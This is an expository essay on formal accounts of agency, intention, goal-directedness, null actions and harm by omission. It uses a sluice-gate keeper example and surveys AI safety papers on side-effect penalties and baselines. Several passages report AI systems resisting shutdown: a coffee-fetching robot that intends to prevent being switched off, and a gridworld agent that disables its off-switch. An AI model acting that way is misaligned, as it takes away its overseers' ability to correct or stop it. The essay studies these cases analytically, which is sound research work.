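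Barandiaran and colleagues instead looked at what a system does for itself. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) lists their three conditions. The system must define its own individuality, be the source of activity in its environment, and regulate that activity by norms. A bacterium qualifies because it maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it can succeed or fail at staying alive. The float does not qualify, because engineers decided where the device ends and what counts as success.

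AI systems can easily satisfy the first proposal, but the second is very hard for them to satisfy. For example, the intentional stance is useful for predicting a chess program, while a program that plans a year ahead might do nothing to keep itself in existence. Engineers can't use either proposal to decide which experiment to run.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn Dennett's idea into an experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its *policy* if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule that determines which option an agent takes in each situation it may observe.

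A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

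0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenter can then change the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

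A mouse passes the test if it switches to the better side after each change, once it has had enough trials to notice. A mouse that always goes right fails, even though it does equally well under the original conditions.

Two further experiments distinguish the mouse's means from its end. In one, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. In the other, the experimenter changes where the cheese is, and the mouse adapts. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that the experimenter could cut off, so the cheese is the mouse's end. This gives Mises's "means" and "ends" a meaning that doesn't depend on whether the mouse feels uneasy.

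In the other experiment, the mouse's choice has no effects. If its policy still changed whenever the cheese moved, it would not be changing for the sake of the cheese. The same test distinguishes the two forecasters. If nothing, including the score, depends on the forecast, the forecaster that compares errors stops adapting, because every number gives the same result. The simpler forecaster keeps matching its numbers to past runs, because it never selected them by their results.

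Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and ends under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, but people and programs do this only roughly. The proof also assumes that no two agents share an end. If a keeper and his assistant both care only about keeping the field dry, the procedure counts them as one agent.

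The test can still reveal an influence that designers have overlooked. Some researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually build such a model from data about past users. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system may influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

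### A sluice controller with its wires reversed

Suppose the river authority installs a small neural network that reads the height of the river and sends either signal A, which closes the gate, or signal B, which opens it. The developers trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that kept floodwater out or let water in during dry spells, so it learned to send A when the river is high and B when it is low. Then an electrician swaps two wires, so that A opens the gate and B closes it.

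If the developers continue training, the network gets no reward for sending A at high water and learns to send B instead. If they have fixed its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, it keeps sending A at high water and the field floods.

The controller passes the test with retraining and fails with fixed weights, although the network was the same in both cases until the electrician arrived. The verdict depends on whether we count training as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They likewise regard the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces.

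It makes sense to call the training an agent, even though the network operates the gate. The fixed network sends A at high water only because A closed the gate during training, and nothing in the network now updates that connection.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) requires an agent to irreversibly transform the information it receives, in a way that can change over time. The paper does not claim that meeting this necessary condition is sufficient for agency. A network with fixed weights and no memory fails the condition because it always processes a given input, such as a river height, in the same way.

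The keeper also needs help to pass the adaptation test. If somebody reverses the gears of his wheel without telling him, he will turn it the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, so we should ask whether we could inform the network too. We can't inform this one, because its only input is the river's height. But a language model with fixed weights could read a message about the swapped wires and send B. Fixed weights therefore don't rule a system out, but it must be able to receive news of the change and respond to it.

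Miehling and colleagues call this kind of response *contextual* adaptation. They build on the same definition and say that a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions:

- It generates actions in the direction of some objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions are related to outcomes.
- When that relation changes, it adapts in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

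They treat all three as matters of degree. A thermostat has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt, while humans can imagine what would have happened otherwise and change their whole strategy. They place language models low on the second scale because, they argue, these models have only correlations between prompts and responses. This argument is open to the same objection as Tiehen's argument about speech acts, which is that a system that learns from correlations in text may learn more than correlations.

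The third condition also deals with Davidson's nervous climber. What his hands do depends on what he believes letting go would achieve, but not in a way that serves his end. If he believed that only a tighter grip would rid him of the weight, the thought might unnerve him just as much, and his hands would still loosen.

### Which outcomes did the agent intend?

A keeper can be an agent without intending all the consequences of his actions. In the logic of choice, a keeper who wants a flood and one who doesn't care had the same two cells. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell them apart.

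Under a simple version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also been certain to cause that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

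Two keepers both leave the gate open, knowing the field will flood. The first values a flood at 5 and would earn 1 by closing the gate. The second doesn't care about the flood, and closing the gate would take effort that he values at -1.

| Keeper | Leaves the gate open | Closes the gate | Closes the gate, but the field floods anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the flood at 5, earns 1 by closing | 5 | 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
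| Doesn't care about the flood, loses 1 by closing | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the flood were certain either way, closing the gate would be worth 6 to the first keeper and leaving it open 5, so the flood was his end in leaving it open. For the second keeper, leaving the gate open is better whether or not the flood is certain, so he did not intend the flood, though he foresaw it. He intended to save himself the effort of closing the gate, because if closing it took no effort, it would be worth 0 to him, the same as leaving it open.

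The formal definition allows for several reasons at once. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in *Y* if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. Suppose a third keeper values the flood at 5 and also loses 1 by closing the gate. Leaving it open is worth 5 to him. If only the flood were certain, closing would be worth 4. If only the effort disappeared, closing would be worth 0. With both fixed, it would be worth 5, so he intended both to flood the field and to save himself the effort. The rule about smaller sets keeps out side effects. Without it, we could add the flood to the second keeper's set, where it would do no work.

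The full definition also applies to particular circumstances. On nights when the river bank will burst and flood the field whatever the keeper does, he does not intentionally cause the flood, however much he welcomes it.

Necessary means count as intended too. If the gate were sure to stay open whatever the first keeper did with the wheel, he would get his flood, and turning the wheel would be at least as good for him as leaving it alone. So he intended the gate to stay open as a means to the flood, although he never touched it. By the same reasoning, if a robot can fetch coffee only by preventing people from switching it off, it intends to prevent them.

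The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. It leaves out nearly certain side effects, such as the deaths of the passengers when somebody blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money. The second keeper may therefore still be to blame for the flood.

A more serious difficulty comes from Davidson's point that a person can have a reason and not act on it. Suppose Larry values a haircut at 5 and a cream soda at 1, and the trip to the barber costs him 0.5. Going is worth 5.5. If he could have the haircut at home, staying would be worth 5, so he would still go for the soda. If he could have both at home, staying would be worth 6. The definition therefore implies that he intended to get both. But Davidson's Larry wanted the soda and went only for the haircut. We can't represent which desire moved him by the values he assigns to the two.

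### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Observers seldom know an agent's values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intention, which checks whether the agent would act differently if an outcome were guaranteed. If the flood were certain, the first keeper would close the gate and collect his money, while the second would stay in his hut. The test agrees with the original definition for an agent that always does what is best for it and breaks ties in a certain way. Without the tie-breaking rule, the test can miss an intention. If the flood were certain, a keeper who wants it but would neither gain nor lose by closing the gate might still stay in his hut.

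The test gives a clear result for some game-playing programs. In the video game CoinRun, the player must collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on such levels still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there. A program trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin.

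Language models are harder to test. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple, so according to the test it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". They also asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It did, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

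Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 balanced helpfulness against harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome. This will often happen with language models, because we usually fix an outcome for them by mentioning it. Similarly, telling the forgetful keeper that the field would flood anyway would remind him of the gate.

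### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The adaptation test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure with degrees, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Like Dennett, they ask how much it helps to predict a system if we assume that it has a certain goal. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision and a possible goal.
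2. For each level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of a forecaster who guesses at random.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best of the policies also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score for a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the average score is

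0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0. Goal-directedness is also 0 for any goal the system cannot affect, so a keeper whose gate has jammed has a goal-directedness of 0 for flooding the field, whatever he believes.

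MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that cross a small grid beside a cliff. Agents that moved at random more often scored lower. For agents that played perfectly, the score fell from 37.8 when one square counted as the goal to 18.9 when four did. Extra goal squares make the task easier, and success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it.

The main objection is that the measure depends only on what a system does in the conditions it actually meets. Suppose high and low water are equally common. The sluice network scores 0.69 before the electrician swaps the wires, because it always does the right thing. If its weights are fixed, it also scores 0.69 afterwards, because always missing a goal counts as equally strong evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but that wouldn't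 help with the rock in the pipe, which also scores 0.69 if somebody models its size as a choice between fitting the pipe and not fitting it.

They suggest that applying the measure under changed conditions may help, which would bring it closer to the adaptation test. They also object, fairly, that the adaptation test requires the modeller to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms. The test can find an agent in a model with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them.

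Their own measure also depends on the choice of variables. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input scores the maximum for the "goal" of producing exactly those outputs. So we learn very little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. We have to measure it towards something the text might cause, such as a bank run.

### Active inference and the number of options

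Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, look at a system's internal states, using three criteria from Davidson's account of action. An agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can explain its actions by tracing them to these internal states.

They argue that models based on *active inference*, a theory from neurobiology, meet all three criteria. Such a model contains probabilities about the state of the world, which correspond to beliefs, and a separate set of probabilities that favour certain observations, which correspond to desires. It chooses actions that minimise *expected free energy*, which is lower for actions that are likely to lead to preferred observations or reduce uncertainty.

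Wilson and colleagues measure agency by *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next. In their example, a maze has cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes to either side, it stays there. In this maze, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options that the agent can tell apart by their results.

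| Position | Options with different expected results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Visiting the cue; going to either side | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| On the left or right | None, since every action has the same result | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| At the cue | Going left; going right; staying at the cue | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

An agent that likes cheese and minimises expected free energy visits the cue first, which raises its empowerment. Wilson and colleagues describe the three levels as intermediate, low and high agency.

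They also distinguish the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If the gate is jammed open, a keeper who thinks he can choose between a dry field and a flooded one has 1 bit of *subjective* empowerment over the field but 0 bits of *objective* empowerment.

But a system can have few options and still be an agent. The agent in the maze loses all its empowerment by walking to the cheese, though its preferences and the way it makes decisions stay the same. Similarly, a prisoner is no less of an agent after somebody locks the cell.

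The measure also fits the first criterion badly, because it ignores what the agent wants. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that takes preferences into account, but an agent that loves cheese would always make the same choices and so always score 0. The second criterion rules out very little, because Wilson and colleagues attribute strange behavior to mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences and never to the agent's way of choosing. Mises similarly held that all action is rational.

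The evidence so far is one small simulation in which the researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand. The results also depend on how a modeller divides up the observations. In a standard version of the maze with 24 possible observations, each action leads to a different observation, so empowerment starts at its maximum.

### Does agency depend on the frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making a set of choices like these, which they call a *reference frame*. They divide Barandiaran's account into four conditions and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on the frame. The sluice network with fixed weights shows how this might work.

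| Condition | A choice that favours calling it an agent | A choice that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | Include the training process | Include only the fixed network |
| It is the source of its actions | Model only the river, the signal and the gate | Include the developers who determined how it responds |
| It has a goal | Count any goal that helps us predict it | Count only goals that serve its own survival |
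| It adapts | Count any change in its signal as the river rises | Count only a change in its policy |

The third condition is the hardest to apply without some further principle, because we can describe anything as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° behaves as if that were its aim, and we could say that a rock's goal is to behave like a rock. Any behaviour is also optimal for a system that values every outcome equally, so behaviour alone can never show that a system has preferences. Abel and colleagues point out that researchers exclude such explanations by adding principles, such as favouring simpler explanations, and that different principles can give different verdicts.

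Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Defenders of minimal agency can also object that a bacterium draws its own boundary by maintaining a membrane, regardless of who is observing it. Abel and colleagues could reply that we chose to treat self-maintenance as what matters. That is true, but our choice does not determine whether the bacterium maintains itself.

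They go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary, because our question often determines which frame to use. If the farmer wants to know whether the rewired controller will flood his field tonight, he should consider only the fixed network, since nobody will retrain it before morning. If the river authority retrains the controller every week and wants to predict its behavior over the next year, the authority should include the training, because by then the controller may have adapted to changes that nobody specified.

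## How formal models represent doing nothing

The rewired controller always sends either signal A or signal B. A keeper can also leave the gate alone, so a model of the keeper needs some way to represent doing nothing. The model that researchers most often use for agents that learn from rewards is the *Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "river high, gate open, field dry";
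- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action;
- a reward function, which gives the agent a number for what it does in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Time passes in steps. At each step the agent observes the state, its policy selects an action, and the transition function determines the next state. That function requires an action as input, so the model can't represent a step at which the agent takes no action. For the keeper to do nothing at noon, "doing nothing" has to be on his list of actions. Modellers call this entry the *null action* or *no-op*, and often write it ∅.

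The result holds only because the transition function requires an input, which would be true even if nobody had ever acted on purpose. It resembles the Austrian axiom that people are always acting but doesn't depend on it.

### What the null action settles

Once doing nothing is on the list, it has consequences and a value like any other action. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and does as well as possible afterwards. Suppose that closing the gate costs 0.5 today, a dry field earns 1 every day from tomorrow, a flooded field never earns anything, and γ is 0.9. Then

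*Q*(close) = −0.5 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5,

and *Q*(∅) = 0. The keeper who leaves the gate alone gives up 8.5. We can work this out without knowing where his leaving it alone took place, or whether it was an event at all.

We can't tell from the null action whether the keeper left the gate alone to achieve an end. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a null action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. By this definition, the keeper who wants a flood, the one who has forgotten the gate and the one who is asleep all take the same action at noon. To tell them apart, we need something else, such as the tests for agency and intention based on how an agent would respond if its circumstances changed.

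Taking the null action is also different from not closing the gate. If the keeper can close the gate, ring the farmer, eat his lunch or do nothing, the last three options all count as not closing it, but only doing nothing is the null action.

*Systems, Actors and Agents* (Burgin, 2017) allows for this by giving every action *a* its own *void action* ¬*a*, which is not performing *a*. The keeper at lunch can then perform two void actions at once, by not closing the gate and not ringing the farmer. Burgin's examples include a person who stands by a river and watches somebody drown, and a person who doesn't steal. As in the deliberative logic of choice, two refusals cancel out, so ¬¬*a* = *a*. Void actions can also combine to form an ordinary action. Somebody who can only run, walk or stand, and who neither runs nor walks, is standing.

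This notation is more precise, but it is no more useful for identifying who refrains. Burgin allows almost anything to be an actor, including mountains, and holds that an actor with no actions is equivalent in its behaviour to an actor with only void actions. A boulder on the river bank would therefore be equivalent in behaviour to a keeper who only ever refrains.

### No output, keep going, switch off

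Researchers often test their ideas in *gridworlds*, small boards on which a program moves one square at a time. Doing nothing there means staying on the same square. Doing nothing is harder to define for a machine that is already running.

| What "doing nothing" means | A car entering a bend | A pump that keeps a field dry |
|---|---|---|
| The controller sends no output | The wheels stay straight and the car leaves the road | The pump keeps its last setting, or stops if it needs a regular signal |
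| The controller keeps the machine doing what it was doing | The car follows the road | The field stays dry |
| The controller switches the machine off | The engine stops and the car rolls on | The field gradually floods |

Krakovna and her co-authors use a similar case to show that the choice of default matters. If a car is on a winding road and the null action always leads to a crash, then spilling coffee in the car makes nothing worse than it would have been by default. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but point out that such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

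Victoria Krakovna, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, listed "How to define inaction outside toy environments?" as an open question in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019). She later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world. Language models raise the same problem. Producing no text, writing a refusal and ending the conversation could each count as doing nothing, and anyone who designs a benchmark of abstention has to choose between them.

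Some designers have used the null action as the standard for measuring everything else an agent does. A poor choice of null action can therefore do more damage than it would if the null action were only one option among many.

### Penalties for side effects

Suppose a robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands in its way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. Krakovna calls this a *side effect*, an impact on the surroundings that the task didn't require. Between about 2017 and 2020, several researchers tried to prevent side effects without listing everything a robot might break. They subtracted from the reward a penalty based on how far the robot had moved the world from some default.

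Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the change by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals that it isn't pursuing. For each one, it compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after the null action:

penalty for *a* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)|,

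where *Q*ᵢ is the Q-value for the *i*th extra goal. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight that the designers choose.

Take a controller that earns 5 for closing the sluice gate. Its only extra goal is crossing the field, which is worth 10 if the field is dry and 2 if it is flooded. The river is rising, so the field will flood if the controller takes the null action. With λ = 1, the figures are:

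| Action | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | 5 | \|10 − 2\| = 8 | −3 |
| Null action | 0 | \|2 − 2\| = 0 | 0 |

The controller lets the field flood. This is perverse, because closing the gate would have made the field easier to cross and earned the controller a reward.

One remedy is to penalise only losses. The controller would then close the gate, because doing so would add no extra penalty. But Turner and his co-authors had a reason to penalise gains as well. Suppose engineers are about to switch off an agent that can disable the switch. An agent that is still running can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. In their gridworld test, the agent with the loss-only penalty disabled the switch, while the one with the full penalty did not, provided it looked far enough ahead. Krakovna and colleagues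 acknowledge that penalising gains may also stop an agent from making desirable changes, as in the case of the keeper's field.

The published formula also divides the penalty by a scale, so that the size of the numbers doesn't matter. One possible scale is the total value of the extra goals after the null action, which here is 2. With λ = 1, closing the gate then scores 5 − 8/2 = 1, so the controller now closes it. If λ is more than 1.25, the controller lets the field flood. Whether the field floods therefore depends on the scale and λ the designers choose, though neither choice has anything to do with whether it ought to flood.

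The null action's own penalty is always zero, because the formula compares it with itself. Turner and his co-authors wanted this, and it makes sense if doing nothing is safe. Their experiments support the method in such settings. It passed all five tests, which included not pushing a crate into a corner and not bumping into a person, even with randomly generated extra goals. But the tests used small boards with an obvious null action, so they are weak evidence about how the method would work for a pump or a car.

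*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the system is running, using *conformal* methods, which set thresholds from the errors seen so far. This gives a statistical guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The paper's standard of comparison is a "baseline action", which need not be doing nothing.

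That freedom can reverse the result in the keeper's case. If the baseline action is closing the gate, closing it has no penalty and yields 5, while leaving it open has a penalty of 8 and yields −8. Adjusting λ can't make up for the wrong baseline, because a larger λ always favours the baseline action. If that action is leaving the gate open, raising λ after a flood to make the controller more cautious makes another flood more likely.

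### A vase on a belt and an open door

Even if we agree on the null action, we have to decide when the agent is supposed to have started taking it. Researchers have compared three baselines:

- The *starting-state* baseline is how things were when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise-inaction* baseline is how things would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

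The starting-state baseline fails when the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it. Once he has eaten it, the agent can no longer do anything with the sushi, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish away from him. With either of the other baselines, the agent has no reason to interfere, because the diner would eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

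In another gridworld, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An agent with the inaction baseline takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks. It does this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. Krakovna calls this *offsetting*. Some versions of the penalty didn't cause it because they ignored changes that the agent could reverse, such as taking the vase off the belt.

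The stepwise-inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, prevents offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so a whole vase becomes the default. Krakovna and her co-authors concluded that this baseline was better than the inaction baseline and adopted a variant of it in a revision of their 2018 paper.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues changed their minds because of an example they give in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase, so the agent should close the door behind it.

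With the stepwise-inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. When it opens the door, it can predict the broken vase and be penalized for that, but the penalty is the same whether or not it means to close the door afterward. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is now the default and leaving the door open brings no penalty. Closing it may even bring one, since that would change what was going to happen. With the inaction baseline, the default is that the agent is still at home with the door shut and the vase whole, so it has a reason to close the door.

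| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi from the diner | Saves the vase | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Leaves the door open |

The harm in the last case comes from a failure to act, and the stepwise-inaction baseline misses it because it ignores how the door came to be open. It would also miss the harm if a keeper opened a closed gate in the morning to let a barge through, then did nothing at noon, and a field flooded. Judged only by his latest step, the keeper let things take their course, but a comparison starting before he opened the gate would count the flood as his doing.

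Krakovna now prefers the inaction baseline and would prevent the offsetting by changing the reward. If the agent earns a reward at every step at which the vase is whole, rather than once for taking it off the belt, it will lose reward by putting the vase back. This works for vases, but Daniel Filan, who interviewed her for AXRP, doubted that it would work for larger tasks, such as inventing a cure for cancer, because nobody can list in advance all the good results of a cure that an agent should not undo. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and called it an open problem.

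### Is the default the agent's fault?

In 2020, Krakovna and her co-authors wrote that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that these are not side effects of the agent's actions because the agent doesn't cause them. The baseline is meant to filter out such outcomes. It represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor desirable.

A reader challenged this in the comments on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020). He thought that killing someone by not doing something feels different from merely not killing someone, and asked whether a baseline could reflect this. Krakovna answered that such judgements play no part in these penalties. She wrote that doing nothing is like never having been deployed, and that if somebody dies while an agent is not deployed, its designers should not count the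 death as the agent's impact. She suspected that the suggestion of responsibility came from the word "killing".

This is a good answer for a cleaning robot in a house where somebody falls ill, but it doesn't fit an agent that has taken over somebody's job. Suppose the river authority dismissed the keeper when it installed the controller. If it had never installed the controller, the keeper would have closed the gate and the field would be dry. If the controller were installed but took the null action all day, the field would flood. "Never deployed" and "deployed, but always doing nothing" are therefore different baselines, and only the second fails to count the flood as an effect of the controller doing nothing. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who introduced the comparison with inaction, defined inaction as the system never having been turned on. Krakovna's experiments use the null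 action instead, which makes no difference in her gridworlds because nobody else would have done the agent's job.

### Harm compared with a default

Some researchers define harm directly and include the default explicitly in the definition. They use *causal models*, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from other variables and from background conditions such as the weather. To find out what would have happened if the keeper had closed the gate, we change his action in the model, keep the weather the same, and recalculate the other variables.

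Keeping the background fixed matters when chance is involved. In an example from Krakovna's interview with AXRP, a diner has a 10% chance of turning up to eat the sushi. If he comes, the agent should let him have it, and if he doesn't, the agent shouldn't destroy it. The agent's action should therefore be compared with what would have happened on that occasion if the agent had done nothing, not with an average over occasions. Krakovna's own penalty could do this only in a simulation, where she could replay the same random numbers.

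Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the common view that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. This leaves open what would have happened instead. They reject the assumption that the alternative is always doing nothing, and require anyone who asks about harm to name a default action. When the outcomes are certain, the harm is

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action).

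When they are uncertain, we take the average of this quantity over what might have happened under the default.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead set a *default utility*, a level of well-being on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Let a dry field be worth 1 to the farmer and a flooded one 0.2. The keeper leaves a working gate open.

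| Default | Does leaving the gate open harm the farmer? |
|---|---|
| Default action: close the gate | Yes, by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Default action: leave the gate open | No, since 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Default utility: 1, since the farmer can count on a dry field | Yes, since 0.2 is less than 1 and closing would have given 1 |
| Default utility: 0.2, since the field floods every spring | No, since the outcome is not below the default |

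The facts about the river, the gate and the keeper are the same in every row, so whether inaction can harm anyone depends on a choice the modeller makes before calculating anything. The model does rule out some answers. If the gate has jammed, leaving it alone harms nobody on either definition, because the field would have flooded whatever the keeper did.

Without a default, the outcome could be compared with the best that the person could have brought about. But then every passer-by who could have turned the wheel harms the farmer by 0.8, and so does a rich stranger who could have bought him a drier field. Such a simple comparison cannot distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them, which philosophers call the *omission problem*. Richens and his co-authors solve it by letting the default vary. The keeper's default is closing the gate and the passer-by's is walking on, so only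 the keeper harms the farmer.

A default utility is less convenient here, because it describes the farmer's situation and not what anyone should do about it. If the default is 1, the passer-by who walks on has contributed to an outcome below it that he could have prevented. The modeller must either accept that the passer-by harmed the farmer or use a lower default when assessing him than when assessing the keeper. A default utility suits cases in which nobody has an obvious default action but the victim has clearly ended up badly off.

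If duties set the default, norms affect who harmed the farmer but not what caused the flood. For example, once the keeper goes off duty at noon, leaving the gate open no longer counts as harming the farmer, but its causal role in the flood is unchanged.

However, duties don't always give the answer we want. The off-duty man who hates the farmer, sees the water coming and stays where he is has the same default as any other passer-by, so he does no harm by this definition. Some people will accept that he is malicious but harmless. Anyone who disagrees has to give him a different default because of his motive, and the causal model doesn't determine whether motives should count. Richens and his co-authors say they have no general method for choosing the default.

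## How people and language models judge and choose inaction

Whether the keeper harms the farmer by leaving the gate open depends on the default we compare his inaction with, and the formal definitions let the modeller choose that default. Psychologists have found that when nobody supplies a default, many people judge harm by inaction as less bad than equal harm by action, even if the agent wanted the harm in both cases. This tendency is called *omission bias*.

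The same name covers a tendency to choose inaction whatever its outcome. A person could have one tendency without the other. For example, he might excuse a keeper who let a field flood but always close the gate himself. *The omission strategy* separates the two and proposes that the way people judge omissions explains why they choose them. If I expect my neighbours to forgive me more easily for letting something happen than for doing it, I have a reason to let it happen.

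### The tennis player and the witness

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, ran six experiments in which they tried to keep the agent's intention and the outcome the same. In the first, 57 students read about John, who is due to play Ivan Lendl in a club tennis final. John knows Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, though he knows a warning would make Ivan change his order. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both endings.

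The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral) to −100. Thirty-seven of the 57 (65%) rated saying nothing as less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect Lyle, who caused it. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or keeps quiet. Thirty-nine students (68%) judged her silence less bad than her lie, and nobody judged it worse. Among students who made a distinction, the ratings differed by 27.6 points on average, but by only one point for five of them.

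In both stories the agent acts by speaking and omits by staying silent. Ellen lies only when she speaks, so any difference in how people judge her statement and her silence may partly reflect their view of lying. Several students did mention that lying is wrong.

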